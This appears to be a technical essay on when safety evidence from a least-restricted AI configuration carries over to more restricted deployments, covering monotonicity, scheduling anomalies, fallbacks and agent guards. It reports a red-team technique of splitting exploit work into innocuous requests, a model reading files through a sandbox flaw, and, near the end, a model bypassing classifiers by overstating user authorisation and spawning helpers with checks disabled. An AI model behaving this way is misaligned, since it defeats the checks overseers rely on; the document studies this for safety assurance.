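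The definition excludes systems like a staircase lamp with a switch at each end. Suppose a switch counts as 1 when it is up, and the lamp is lit when exactly one switch is up. Raising a switch then turns the lamp on if the other switch is down, but off if the other is up, so φ(1, 0) = 1 and φ(1, 1) = 0.

The definition applies to a family of deployments if we treat each safeguard as a component and count the system as working when the risk is at or below *t*. The simplest form of the dominance argument is that if the family passes in state *y*, then by the last condition it also passes in every state with the same safeguards and more.

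The definition also explains why the argument fails for known biological weapons, a hazard for which Fable needs its safeguards. If *c*⋆ has every safeguard off and still passes, then φ(0, …, 0) = 1 and, by monotonicity, φ = 1 in every state, so no safeguard is needed. Esary and Marshall exclude this system, which always works, because none of its components is essential.

Real safeguards usually work only some of the time. Let *h*(*p*) be the probability that the system works when component *i* works with probability *p*ᵢ. If the components are independent, then

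*h*(*p*) = *p*ᵢ · *h*(*p* with *i* working) + (1 − *p*ᵢ) · *h*(*p* with *i* failed).

A coherent system is at least as likely to work when safeguard *i* works as when it fails. Raising *p*ᵢ gives more weight to the first case, so *h* can't decrease. Monotonicity therefore extends to unreliable safeguards, provided that changing one doesn't affect the others.

Without that condition, adding a safeguard can make a deployment less safe. Suppose a filter stops 90% of harmful requests and refusal training stops 80% of the rest, so that 0.1 × 0.2 = 2% get through. A third safeguard that stops half of what remains should reduce this to 1%. But if adding it also changes the wording of requests so that the filter stops only 50% of them, 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 5% get through. The three safeguards together then let through more harmful requests than the original two, even though each still stops some.

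Esary and Marshall also connect coherence with how systems fail over time. They say a device has a life if it works continuously until it fails and then stays failed. If every component of a coherent system has a life, so does the system. The converse also holds if, roughly, any component can fail while the others are in any state. In a system that isn't coherent, the failure of one component can make a failed system work again, as when lowering one of two raised switches lights the lamp.

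Engineers can require coherence when they design a system, but the definition gives no reason to expect it of a system that already exists, such as a set of AI safeguards.

### Graham's scheduling anomalies

Monotonicity can fail even when every component works perfectly. Graham (1966), in *Bounds for Certain Multiprocessing Anomalies*, studied a set of identical processors that share a list of tasks. Some tasks can't start until others finish. Whenever a processor becomes free, it starts the first ready task on the list and works on it without interruption. If no task is ready, it waits until another processor finishes a task.

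*Greed in Resource Scheduling* (1989) calls methods of this kind greedy because they make the best local choice at each decision point. They are fast, but the schedules they produce can finish later when there are more processors, shorter tasks or fewer waiting rules, even though one would expect each of these changes to help or at least cause no delay.

The standard example, which Harvey Mudd College's *Scheduling Anomalies* works through for several cases, has nine tasks. T1 takes 3 units of time; T2, T3 and T4 take 2 each; T5 to T8 take 4 each; and T9 takes 9. The list is in numerical order. T9 must wait for T1, and T5 to T8 must wait for T4. The table shows when each processor runs each task.

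| | Three processors | Four processors | Three processors, every task one unit shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor 1 | T1 (0–3), T9 (3–12) | T1 (0–3), T8 (3–7) | T1 (0–2), T5 (2–5), T8 (5–8) |
| Processor 2 | T2 (0–2), T4 (2–4), T5 (4–8), T7 (8–12) | T2 (0–2), T5 (2–6), T9 (6–15) | T2 (0–1), T4 (1–2), T6 (2–5), T9 (5–13) |
| Processor 3 | T3 (0–2), T6 (4–8), T8 (8–12) | T3 (0–2), T6 (2–6) | T3 (0–1), T7 (2–5) |
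| Processor 4 | None | T4 (0–2), T7 (2–6) | None |
| Finishing time | 12 | 15 | 13 |

With three processors, T4 ends at time 4. Nothing else is ready when T1 ends at time 3, so the long task T9 starts immediately. With a fourth processor, T4 starts at once and ends at time 2, so T5 to T8 are ready earlier. They are ahead of T9 on the list and occupy all four processors by time 3. T9 can't start until time 6, and the last task ends at time 15.

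Shortening every task by one unit has a similar effect. T1 and T4 now end together at time 2, and T5, T6 and T7 take the three processors. T9 starts at time 5 and ends at 13, although the total work has fallen from 34 units to 25. Removing the rule that T5 to T8 must wait for T4 gives a still later finishing time of 16 on three processors.

Harvey Mudd College blames the priority rule, which is easy to apply but misses improvements that require breaking the order of the list. Moving T9 ahead of T5 on the list restores a finishing time of 12 with four processors and gives 10 with the shorter tasks. Graham proved that when someone adds processors and changes nothing else, there is always a new list that finishes no later than before. The extra processor therefore does no harm if the scheduler also adapts the list, but a simple comparison of "more" with "less" keeps everything else fixed, including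 the list.

Graham also proved how bad the anomalies can get. Let ω be the original finishing time on *n* processors and ω′ the new time on *n*′ processors, after any combination of a changed list, shorter tasks and fewer waiting rules. Then

ω′/ω ≤ 1 + (*n* − 1)/*n*′.

The proof bounds the total time the *n*′ processors spend working and idle. The tasks take at most *n*ω of processor time, because the original *n* processors finished them all by time ω. Whenever a processor is idle in the new schedule, another processor is working on a task from a chain that must run in sequence. That chain also had to run in sequence in the original schedule, so it lasts at most ω, and at most *n*′ − 1 processors are idle during it. Adding work and idle time gives *n*′ω′ ≤ *n*ω + (*n*′ − 1)ω, and dividing by *n*′ω gives the bound.

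For the move from three processors to four, the bound is 1.5, so the finishing time can't exceed 18. An engineer who had tested only three processors could promise to meet a deadline of 18 with four. But the bound depends on the exact scheduling rule. An AI developer that suspects its safeguards interact has no corresponding theorem that limits how far the risk can rise.

### Cache hits that slow a program down

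Designers of safety-critical software, such as the software that controls a car's brakes, need to know the longest time a program can take. Much of the uncertainty comes from the cache, a small fast memory that holds recently used data. Looking for data in the cache results in a hit if the data are there and a miss if they aren't, in which case the processor has to wait for slower memory. An analyst who doesn't know which will happen would naturally assume a miss every time and treat the resulting total as the worst case.

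Lundqvist and Stenström (1999), in *Timing Anomalies in Dynamically Scheduled Microprocessors*, showed that this assumption is wrong for processors that decide the order of instructions while the program runs, because a cache hit at one instruction can lengthen the whole run. *What is a Timing Anomaly?* illustrates this with five instructions on a processor that can run them out of order but prefers older ones.

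A simplified version with invented timings has four instructions. Instruction A loads data and takes 2 cycles on a cache hit or 8 on a miss. B needs the result of A. B and C each take 2 cycles on the same arithmetic unit, and C can use it from cycle 2. D needs the result of C and takes 8 cycles on a different unit. If B and C are ready at the same time, B goes first because it is older.

- On a hit, A ends at cycle 2 and B runs until cycle 4. C then runs until cycle 6 and D until cycle 14.
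- On a miss, B isn't ready at cycle 2, so C runs until cycle 4 and D until cycle 12. B runs from cycle 8 to cycle 10 in the meantime.

The hit saves 6 cycles at instruction A but makes the program 2 cycles slower. Reineke et al. describe another way this can happen. After a hit, the processor may have time to fetch data for a predicted branch, which can push out data the program needs. After a miss, the correct branch is known before the processor can fetch data for the wrong one. They trace this line of work back to Graham but find his bounds useless for their purposes because his processors are identical, whereas the units inside a real processor differ.

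*What is a Timing Anomaly?* reports broad agreement that pipelines that run instructions in order, without caches, are free of timing anomalies. Caches that discard the least recently used data are also free of them. Some other rules for discarding data, including first in, first out, cause anomalies. Even a fairly simple processor can have them, as *Timing Anomalies Reloaded* (2010) demonstrated with the LEON2.

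Analysts therefore have to show that a particular design is monotonic before they can use local worst cases. Otherwise they may have to examine both a hit and a miss for each uncertain instruction, and each one doubles the number of combinations, just as each on/off safeguard does. Lundqvist and Stenström instead proposed modifying the program so that anomalies can't occur.

### Restrictions that only remove behaviours

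In both Graham's example and the cache example, the change makes the system do something new, running T8 before T9 in the first and B before C in the second. A restriction that only removes possible behaviours can't cause this kind of surprise, and for many requirements it guarantees that safety carries over.

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) describes a system as the set *T* of all its possible runs, where each run is a sequence of states. Some requirements apply to runs individually, for example that a program must never send data over the network after reading a file. Such a requirement corresponds to a set *P* of acceptable runs, and the system meets it if every possible run is acceptable, that is, if *T* ⊆ *P*.

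Suppose a restricted system has the runs *T*′, all of which were possible before. Then *T*′ ⊆ *T* ⊆ *P*, so the restricted system also meets the requirement. Software developers rely on this when they turn a general specification into a concrete program. In *Information Flow in Systems with Schedulers (Part II)*, van der Meyden and Zhang define refinement as moving to a model with fewer behaviours.

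A safeguard that withholds a tool comes close to only removing behaviours, though the model may try something else instead. A filter that replaces an answer with a refusal doesn't fit the definition, because the unfiltered deployment might never have produced that refusal. *T*′ can therefore contain runs that aren't in *T*.

A weaker condition is enough in simple cases. Let *B* be the set of runs that end with the filter's refusal. If every run of the filtered deployment is in *T* or *B*, and every run in *B* is acceptable, then *T*′ ⊆ *T* ∪ *B* ⊆ *P*. The developer only has to check that the new endings are harmless with respect to the hazard in question.

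The condition is harder to meet if the conversation continues. After a refusal, the user can rephrase the request, and the model then responds to a conversation that includes the refusal. That conversation couldn't have occurred without the filter, so tests of *c*⋆ don't cover it. A fallback creates new runs more directly, because another model writes part of the conversation.

### Requirements that compare runs

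Removing behaviours can also make a system less safe if the requirement concerns several runs together. Clarkson and Schneider call a requirement on the whole set of runs a hyperproperty. In their simplest example, a program holds a secret bit and may output 0 or 1 whatever the secret is, so an observer learns nothing from the output.

| Secret | Outputs of the original program | Output of the restricted program |
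|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 |

The restricted program always outputs the secret. Every run it can produce was also possible in the original program, and no single run looks wrong. The leak is visible only when one compares runs with different secrets and sees that the output always matches the secret. Kestrel Institute's *Hyperproperties Project* concludes more generally that removing behaviours can make a secure system insecure.

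An AI safeguard could have the same effect. Suppose a deployment can read a confidential file but answers yes or no at random when a user asks whether the file names a certain company. The developer then adds a filter that removes false statements. Only the correct answer can now get through, so the filter reduces misinformation but reveals whether the file names the company. This is one reason to state monotonicity separately for each hazard.

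Some requirements that compare runs still hold when runs are removed. Clarkson and Schneider identify these as exactly the subset-closed requirements, which are those where if a set of runs meets the requirement, so does every subset of it. One example is the requirement that any two runs that look the same to an outsider at the start must continue to look the same. Removing runs can't create a pair that violates it.

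Another example is a secret split into several shares, which anyone who has all the shares can reconstruct. The system must never output all the shares, even across different runs. If the original system can't output them all, a system with only some of its runs can't either. The same reasoning would apply to a user who asks for the parts of a dangerous procedure in separate conversations. If *c*⋆ can't supply all the parts across all its possible conversations, removing some of those conversations won't help the user.

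If a requirement calls for certain runs to exist, removing runs can violate it. For example, one secrecy requirement is that, for any two runs, a third combines the secret inputs of one with the publicly visible events of the other. The third run keeps an observer from ruling out a possible secret. A restriction that removes it can therefore make two previously safe runs unsafe.

Removing runs can also make an average worse, which matters most for the dominance argument because developers usually state risk as a probability or rate. Clarkson and Schneider use the example of a service whose mean response time across all runs must not exceed one second. If nine runs take 0.5 seconds and one takes 5, the mean is 0.95 seconds. Removing five of the fast runs raises it to 1.4 seconds, although no run has become slower.

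A filter's effect on the risk of an AI deployment depends on what replaces a blocked answer. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 answers are harmful, and a badly designed filter blocks 490 harmless answers but none of the harmful ones. If the deployment returns a refusal in place of each blocked answer, the share of harmful responses stays at 2%. If it instead generates new answers until one passes the filter, the share rises to 3.9%, because 20 of the 510 answers that can pass are harmful. Regenerating answers raises the risk whenever the filter blocks a larger fraction of harmless answers than of harmful ones.

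Clarkson and Schneider point out that a limit on the maximum response time in each run, unlike a limit on the mean, is sure to still hold when runs are removed. The corresponding claim for an AI family would be that *c*⋆ gives no harmful answer in any run. That is much stronger than a limit of 5 in 1,000, and no finite number of sampled conversations can establish it.

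## When one configuration counts as less restricted than another

The order premise of a dominance argument is that every member of the family is at least as restricted as the tested variant *c*⋆. To check it, a developer needs a rule for comparing configurations. "Less restricted" can mean that a configuration has fewer safeguards switched on, that it can produce more outputs, or that a user can get more done with it. These meanings often agree, but they sometimes rank the same two configurations differently, and each leaves some pairs unranked.

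### Three definitions

Let *S*(*c*) be the set of safeguards that are on in configuration *c*, *T*(*c*) the set of outputs it can produce, and *G*ᵥ(*c*) the set of tasks that user *v* can complete with its help.

| Definition | *c* is at least as restricted as *c*′ if | How the developer checks |
|---|---|---|
| By safeguards | *S*(*c*) contains all of *S*(*c*′) | Reads the settings |
| By outputs | *T*(*c*′) contains all of *T*(*c*) | Compares what each configuration can produce |
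| By results | *G*ᵥ(*c*′) contains all of *G*ᵥ(*c*) | Has user *v* attempt the tasks with both |

The definition by safeguards is the easiest to apply because the developer knows the settings before running any test. Under this definition, one configuration is less restricted than another only if the second has all of the first's safeguards and at least one more. A configuration with one strong filter has fewer safeguards than a configuration with two weak filters, but the definition doesn't rank them because the strong filter isn't one of the two.

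The number of safeguards counted would also depend on how the developer divides up the system. For cybersecurity, Anthropic screens all of Claude Fable 5.1's traffic with a probe, a detector that reads the model's internal activity, and passes whatever the probe flags to a separate language model for closer review. That could count as one safeguard or two. Recording a safeguard as "on" also leaves out how much it blocks. Fable 5.1's cyber filter lets any user search source code for vulnerabilities but is designed to block the same search in compiled programs. If Anthropic moved that boundary, the filter would become more or less restrictive but would still be recorded as on.

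Software developers use the definition by outputs when they refine a program. Its advantage is that any requirement on individual runs carries over to the more restricted system. But the definition is hard to apply to a language model, which picks each word or part of a word at random, usually from a distribution that gives every option some chance. Almost any text is then possible with or without refusal training. The developer could count only outputs above some minimum probability, but making one output rarer makes others more common, and some of those may cross the minimum. The restricted configuration would then have outputs that the unrestricted one lacked.

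The definition by results is closest to the hazard in cases of misuse, where the harm is something a user accomplishes. But it depends on who the user is and what other tools they have. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired to attack Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards, spent about 74 hours trying and never got a working exploit from Fable alone. In four sessions, its testers got one by splitting the work into requests that looked harmless and using a second, less capable model for the critical steps. Someone without that second model, or without the skill to split the task, would have got less out of the same configuration.

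The choice of definition determines which premise is hard to establish. A developer that orders configurations by safeguards can check the order premise in minutes but still has to show monotonicity. A developer that orders them by results on the harmful tasks has to test every member of the family to check the order premise, and the dominance argument was supposed to avoid that testing.

### Where the definitions disagree

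Suppose a coding model writes a working program on 30 of every 100 attempts. The developer adds a checker that discards programs that don't run and makes the model try again. The deployment is now more restricted if we compare possible outputs, because broken programs never reach the user. It is less restricted if we compare results, because the user gets a working program almost every time, including when the program is an attack. It is equally restricted if we compare safeguards, because the checker is there for quality.

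The ranking of two configurations can also depend on the user. Suppose one configuration has a filter for openly harmful requests and a tool that runs code, and another has neither. A novice who asks openly for an attack gets more help from the configuration without the filter, while an expert who can phrase each step innocently gets more from the one with the tool. A developer that wants a single order based on results has to require each ranking to hold for every relevant user, which leaves more pairs unranked.

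The definitions mostly agree in a real case from cybersecurity. Under Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), vetted security professionals can apply for one of three levels of access with progressively fewer blocks. Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware. Red Team Access adds attacks on systems that the user has permission to test. Specialized Access extends this to high-risk systems such as power grids. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 five times on each of ten multistage cyber challenges. The table combines the results from Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) with the figure for no safeguards from ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026).

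| Setting of Opus 5.5 | Attempts with a block | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the programme | 50 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Defense Access | 46 of 50 | 4 of 50 |
| Red Team Access | 0 of 50 | 34 of 50 |
| No safeguards | None | 67.6% |

Each level permits everything the previous one does and more, so for this model and this hazard the settings have a single order from most to least restricted. Ranking them by success rate gives the same order until the last step, where Red Team Access (68%) and no safeguards (67.6%) are the same within any reasonable margin of error. The 67.6% must come from a different number of trials, since it isn't a whole number of attempts out of 50.

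Red Team Access still has safeguards that can block actions such as deploying ransomware or testing high-risk safety systems, according to Help Net Security. None of the ten challenges triggered those blocks, so the test couldn't detect a difference between the two settings. A challenge involving a power grid might have separated them. Ordering configurations by test results can therefore miss differences that appear only on untested tasks.

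### Partial orders and incomparable configurations

Mathematicians call a relation like these a partial order if it meets three conditions. Everything ranks at least as high as itself. If *a* ranks at least as high as *b* and *b* at least as high as *c*, then *a* ranks at least as high as *c*. And two different things can't each rank at least as high as the other. A partial order can rank every pair, as with whole numbers, but it doesn't have to. Containment, for example, leaves two sets unranked when neither contains the other. The orders by outputs and by results meet the third condition only if configurations with identical outputs or results count as one.

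Two configurations are incomparable if neither is less restricted than the other. In the simplest case, one has only a cyber filter and the other has only a biology filter, so neither set of safeguards contains the other. The same is true of the two versions of Claude Mythos 5 that Anthropic described in June. A developer could decide that one filter matters more, but that would be a judgement about risk, which the order premise can't rely on.

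Data retention makes it less obvious which configuration is less restricted. The Cyber Verification Program generally requires members to let Anthropic store their traffic so that it can look for misuse. A business customer outside the programme, whose data Anthropic doesn't retain, faces more blocks but leaves no such record, so each has a safeguard that the other lacks. Organisations that already have approval to use Fable 5.1 or Mythos 5.1 without retention are exempt from the storage requirement, so membership of the programme doesn't settle which safeguards apply.

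Most pairs of configurations in a large family are incomparable. Ten independent on/off safeguards give 1,024 configurations and 523,776 pairs. In a ranked pair, each safeguard is off in both configurations, on in both, or on only in the more restricted one. That gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations, of which 1,024 compare a configuration with itself. The remaining 58,025 are about 11% of all pairs, so the order by safeguards doesn't rank the other 89%.

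A theorem that Emanuel Sperner published in 1928 gives the size of the largest group in which no configuration is less restricted than any other. For *n* switches it is

*n*! / (⌊*n*/2⌋! × ⌈*n*/2⌉!),

where the brackets round *n*/2 down and up. For ten switches this is 10!/(5! × 5!) = 252, and the group consists of all the configurations with exactly five safeguards on.

A counting argument shows why no larger group exists. The ten safeguards can be switched on one at a time in 10! = 3,628,800 different sequences, each passing through eleven increasingly restricted configurations. Two incomparable configurations never appear in the same sequence. A configuration with *k* safeguards on appears in *k*! × (10 − *k*)! sequences, which is smallest, at 14,400, when *k* is 5. Each member of the group therefore appears in at least 14,400 sequences that contain no other member, so the group can have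 at most 3,628,800/14,400 = 252 members.

If a developer sold exactly those 252 configurations, no member could serve as the bounding case for any other. Real families are much smaller, but to have a single bounding case, a family of any size needs a least element, meaning one member that is less restricted than all the rest. Even a family of 1,024 has a least element if it includes the configuration with everything off.

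### Safeguards and users as separate dimensions

Fable has more filters than Mythos, but its users aren't vetted. Vetting is also a safeguard, so neither deployment is less restricted overall.

The Cyber Verification Program follows the same pattern at each level. Anthropic accepts individual researchers and customers on ordinary subscription plans for Defense Access, but only organisations can apply for Red Team Access. The level with the fewest restrictions is for a small group authorised to test safety-critical systems, and Anthropic vets each member together with the US government, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. The settings of Opus 5.5 can be ranked from most to least restricted if the developer compares only their cyber blocks. But each step that removes blocks also tightens admission, so no two settings can be ranked if the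 developer also compares who has access.

A deployment with fewer safeguards can carry less risk if fewer attackers can use it. Suppose 100 users of a public deployment want to carry out an attack, and its safeguards limit each attacker's chance of success to 1 in 1,000. The expected number of successful attacks is 0.1. A vetted deployment of the same model has fewer safeguards, so each attacker succeeds 1 time in 20, but only one attacker passes the vetting. The expected number is then 0.05, so the vetted deployment is safer. If four attackers pass the vetting and the safeguards stay the same, the expected number rises to 0.2 and the public deployment is safer.

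The developer can avoid this problem by comparing safeguards for one fixed group of users and handling the difference between groups under the context premise. The bounding case is then the public using the weaker set of safeguards. In the example, 100 attackers with a 1 in 20 chance each give 5 expected attacks, which is 50 times the risk of the public deployment and at least 25 times that of the vetted one. The bound is valid, but a developer whose limit is 1 expected attack would reject the family even though both real deployments are within the limit.

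### Fallback as a substitution

A fallback replaces the main model's answer with another model's instead of only removing it. A deployment with a fallback and the same deployment without one can therefore each give answers that the other can't, so neither is less restricted than the other when they are compared by their outputs.

When configurations are ranked by test results, a fallback usually falls between an open answer and a refusal. In June, Anthropic ran cyber tests on Fable 5 in a mode that blocked flagged requests, and the model made no progress. In September, Anthropic reported that the classifiers fired consistently across its cyber tests, so Fable 5.1 with fallback performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8. The tests used different versions of the model, but they show that results depend heavily on how a flagged request is handled. A developer that records only "cyber classifier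 on" would count a deployment that gives no help as equally restricted as one that gives as much help as Opus 4.8.

Even ordering configurations by results fails if the older model refuses less reliably than the main one, and Anthropic found that fallbacks changed the measured behaviour of its deployments.

The configurations in that audit are incomparable. Mythos 5.1 was less restricted than Fable 5.1 for cybersecurity but more restricted for biology, although Anthropic presents Mythos as the version with looser safeguards. Anthropic ran Fable with all its classifiers, and flagged requests fell back to Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and to Opus 5 for biology and AI research. It ran Mythos with every classifier except the cyber ones and without fallback, so a flag could only stop the model from continuing. A flagged biology request would therefore get an answer from Opus 5 in the Fable configuration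 and no answer in the Mythos one.

### One name for several configurations

A developer can't order its configurations until it has identified them, and product names don't reliably identify them. In the September system card, Anthropic uses the names Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 for quite different settings.

| Part of the system card | Name | Configuration |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | Mythos 5.1 | Certain safeguards relaxed for vetted users |
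| Passage on test methods | Mythos 5.1 | No safeguards |
| Tests of cyber capability | Mythos 5.1 | Safeguards off, reached through the developer interface |
| Tests with harmful requests | Either name | Production safeguards off, with or without a system prompt |
| Audit of fallbacks | Mythos 5.1 | All classifiers on except those for cyber |

The names are most confusing in the tests with harmful requests. Anthropic says the two are interchangeable there unless it distinguishes them. Where it does, "Mythos 5.1" means the model without a system prompt, and "Fable 5.1" means the model on the consumer site with a system prompt. But the main results table lists both settings under Fable 5.1. Neither setting included the extra production safeguards, which are the only difference between Fable and Mythos in the rest of the card.

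Anthropic also uses both names when describing a single incident. During outside testing, the model used a flaw in a partner's sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, to read files it shouldn't have had access to. Anthropic calls the model Mythos 5.1 in the executive summary and Fable 5.1 in the detailed account. The difference doesn't matter for a claim about the weights, but it does for a claim about a configuration, because a reader can't tell from the name which classifiers were running.

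The names have since become less precise. Anthropic adjusts the safeguards on Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models according to the customer's level in the Cyber Verification Program, so "Mythos 5.1" now covers at least three cyber settings. "Fable 5.1" also covers more than one, because it falls back to Opus 4.8 on most interfaces but not all. In September, Anthropic said its cyber tests with safeguards off reflected what people with access to Mythos 5.1 for cybersecurity would have. That is no longer true for customers with Defense Access, who still face many blocks.

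The statement "we tested Mythos 5.1" doesn't establish the order premise in a safety case unless the developer also lists the settings of the tested variant and of every member it wants to cover.

### A test-only variant with every safeguard off

The developer can avoid most of these problems by building the missing least element, a variant used only for testing, with every safeguard switched off and every tool that any member of the family has. When configurations are compared by their sets of safeguards, this variant is less restricted than every member, because its set is empty and the empty set is contained in every other set. The two Mythos configurations can remain incomparable with each other, since each is more restricted than the test variant.

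Since nobody deploys this variant, there are no records of real use to check the tests against. Millions of ordinary conversations can reveal a problem that testers didn't think of, but those conversations take place in the restricted configurations. Anthropic would never give the public an unfiltered model, so any estimate of what the public would do with one comes from a simulation or a small group of hired testers.

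Refusal training causes a harder problem, because the developer can't remove it without using different weights. For its cyber tests of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used the final weights and switched off the safeguards around the model, but the model could still refuse. Its biology tests used a helpful-only snapshot, which refused far less but wasn't the model that customers receive.

The helpful-only snapshot has less restrictive safeguards than the final model, but its results may not be those of a less restricted model, because it lacks the later training and helpful-only models sometimes underperform. Anthropic considers its snapshot representative of the final model, but this is a claim about abilities, and the settings alone can't establish it.

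## Safeguards placed around the model: filters, blocks and fallbacks

A variant with every safeguard off is a valid bounding case only if switching safeguards on never makes the deployment more dangerous. For filters and other safeguards outside the model, this depends mainly on what happens after a block. A filter that ends the exchange with a fixed refusal can't increase misuse, but some risks can rise if another model takes over or an agent carries on with its task.

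### A final filter in a single exchange

Suppose a user sends one request, the model writes an answer, and a filter either delivers the answer or replaces it with a fixed refusal. The exchange then ends. Let *R* be the probability that the model's answer is harmful and *b* the share of harmful answers that the filter blocks. The probability that the user receives a harmful answer is

*R*′ = (1 − *b*)*R* ≤ *R*.

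Even a bad filter satisfies this inequality. A filter that misses every harmful answer leaves the risk at *R*, and false alarms only replace harmless answers with refusals. A refusal may harm a user who needed the answer, but that is a separate hazard.

The result depends on the filter acting last, so that it can't affect what the model writes. The result doesn't cover filters that make the model try again or safeguards that rewrite the request.

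The result holds even against a skilled attacker, because no request, including the attacker's best one, succeeds more often against the filtered deployment than against the unfiltered one. The same is true of repeated attempts in separate conversations, as long as the attacker makes the same attempts against both deployments.

More filters of this kind can't increase misuse either. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the benefit of adding a second filter as

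*p*₁ × (1 − P(second fails | first fails)),

where *p*₁ is the share of attacks that get past the first. If 20 of 100 attacks get past the first filter and the second misses 15 of those, the second filter prevents 5 attacks. If it misses all 20, it prevents none, but the benefit is never negative. The formula applies only if both filters examine the same input.

### Fallback to another model

With a fallback, a flagged user gets an answer from a second model instead of a refusal. Anthropic measured the effect on Fable 5.1 with a shortened version of its automated behavioural audit. In the audit, one model sets up situations that might provoke bad behaviour and plays the user, and another scores the responses on several dozen measures. The shortened version had about 720 investigations per configuration, all with simulated tools.

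Mythos ran without fallback or the cyber classifiers. Fable's fallback caused minor regressions on several measures and in the overall score for misaligned behaviour. Anthropic attributes this to the older models answering some requests that Mythos 5.1 on its own would have refused. The conversation then continued with the less aligned model, so a single flag could affect more than one answer. Anthropic had seen the same pattern with Claude Opus 5.

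Mythos scored slightly worse than Fable on disallowed cyberoffense, meaning willing help with attacks that have no legitimate use. Anthropic attributes this to Mythos's lack of cyber classifiers. Fable has more classifiers than Mythos, but neither configuration was safer on every measure.

The audit is good evidence that a fallback can make behaviour worse, but weak evidence of how much worse. The two configurations differed in both their cyber classifiers and their fallback, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either. Running Fable twice with the same classifiers, once with fallback and once with plain blocks, would isolate the fallback's effect. The scenarios also concentrate on misuse and other edge cases, which probably trigger classifiers more often than ordinary work does.

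Anthropic adds that the older models are less capable of giving an attacker real help. At scores this low, the misuse measures mostly reflect how readily a model gives slight help and provide little information about how much damage that help could do.

#### The share of sessions that fall back

Let *q* be the share of sessions that the fallback model handles, *r*₁ the main model's rate of harmful incidents and *r*₂ the fallback model's rate. If flagged sessions are otherwise like the rest, the overall rate is

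*R* = (1 − *q*)*r*₁ + *q* *r*₂.

Suppose the main model causes 2 incidents per 10,000 sessions, the fallback model causes 10, and the limit is 3.

| Share of sessions with fallback | Main model's part | Fallback model's part | Total per 10,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 5% | 1.9 | 0.5 | 2.4 |
| 12.5% | 1.75 | 1.25 | 3.0 |
| 15% | 1.7 | 1.5 | 3.2 |

Monotonicity fails as soon as any session falls back, because the total is higher than 2 at every fallback share above 0%. The dominance argument's conclusion can still be correct when the share is small. A developer that tested only the main model and certified the whole family would be right if 5% of sessions fell back, but wrong at any share above 12.5%.

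In Anthropic's early data for Fable 5, the share averaged below 5%. It can be much higher for a particular customer, such as a security company whose ordinary work resembles the requests that the cyber classifiers are designed to detect. It also changes whenever the developer retunes a classifier, even if both models stay the same.

False alarms count towards the share too. Anthropic set Fable 5.1's cyber classifiers to block some harmless requests as a safety margin. A false alarm usually matters little when the hazard is misuse, because the user wasn't trying to do harm. But when the hazard is a model taking harmful actions on its own initiative, each false alarm moves the user to a model more likely to take them.

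#### Flagged sessions are different

The formula above assumes that the main model is equally risky in flagged and unflagged sessions. A classifier that works should flag the riskier ones. If *m* is the main model's incident rate in the flagged sessions and *f* is the fallback model's rate in the same sessions, the fallback changes the overall rate by

*q*(*f* − *m*).

Throughout the next table, the main model has an overall rate of 2 per 10,000. The classifier flags 5% of sessions, and the fallback model has a rate of 10 per 10,000 in those sessions.

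| Main model's rate in unflagged sessions | Main model's rate in flagged sessions | Overall rate without fallback | Overall rate with fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 21 | 2.0 | 1.45 |
| 2.1 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.5 |

In the second row, the main model often gives in to dangerous requests, so replacing it with the fallback model is an improvement. In the third, the main model already refuses them all, so the fallback model can only do worse. Anthropic's explanation of its audit describes a case like the third row. A developer therefore has to compare the two models on the requests that the classifier flags, instead of relying on their average rates.

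The comparison also depends on whether the developer counts incidents or weighs them by severity. With rates of 2 and 10, a fallback increases the number of incidents, but the expected damage still falls if each of the older model's incidents does less than a fifth as much damage as one of the newer model's. The same fallback could then fail monotonicity for "the model helps an attacker" and satisfy it for "an attack succeeds".

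A block that ends the conversation avoids the problem because no second model answers. Anthropic uses blocks of this kind as well as fallbacks. The blocks bring the deployment closer to the single exchange with a final filter, but the user gets no answer.

### Agents that carry on after a block

An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps and uses tools to act on files, accounts or websites. A safeguard for agents usually checks an action before the agent carries it out. If the action fails the check, the agent can still look for another way to finish its task.

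Some safeguards can enforce a requirement whatever the agent does next. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) built a checker that compares every proposed tool call with a formal policy and runs only permitted calls. They proved that the checker applies the policy correctly. In simulated customer service with five models, the unguarded agents executed at least 33 forbidden calls and the guarded agents executed none. If a blocked agent tries another call, the checker tests that call too, so repeated attempts don't weaken the guarantee.

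The guarantee covers only the formal policy, which left out rules that a tool check can't enforce. It holds only if every consequential action passes through the checker with accurate information about the situation. When a language model judged the executed calls against the full rules, it found violations in 9.7% of unguarded episodes and 5.6% of guarded ones. The guard also lowered task success from 72.7% to 68.9% when it gave no reason for a denial. When it gave an explanation and a hint, success was 70.9%, not significantly different from the unguarded figure.

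A block changes what happens later, which matters for hazards outside the policy. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) gives an example from agents that store memories of a conversation and use them to answer questions. A screen for suspicious text blocked one turn out of 150 in a harmless conversation. The agent then built different memories from the later turns, and only 31% of its answers matched the unguarded agent's word for word. When a different screen blocked nothing, all the answers matched. The answers didn't become detectably less accurate, but tests of the unguarded agent would not have covered most of them.

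#### Workarounds and impossible tasks

An agent can also try to get around a block. Anthropic's internal monitoring of the model behind Fable and Mythos 5.1 found cases in which the model worked around a safety classifier, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In related cases, it tried to get past a malfunctioning permission check or to start helper agents with checks disabled. Each behaviour appeared in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. The model was trying to finish the user's task, and Anthropic found no sign of a separate goal. A further check stopped several of the attempts Anthropic describes.

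The 0.01% figure is a share of all completions, including those in which nothing blocked the model. If one completion in 1,000 runs into a block, 0.01% of all completions is 10% of the blocked ones. The monitoring results don't include the rate per block, which a developer would need to judge whether a stricter classifier causes more workarounds.

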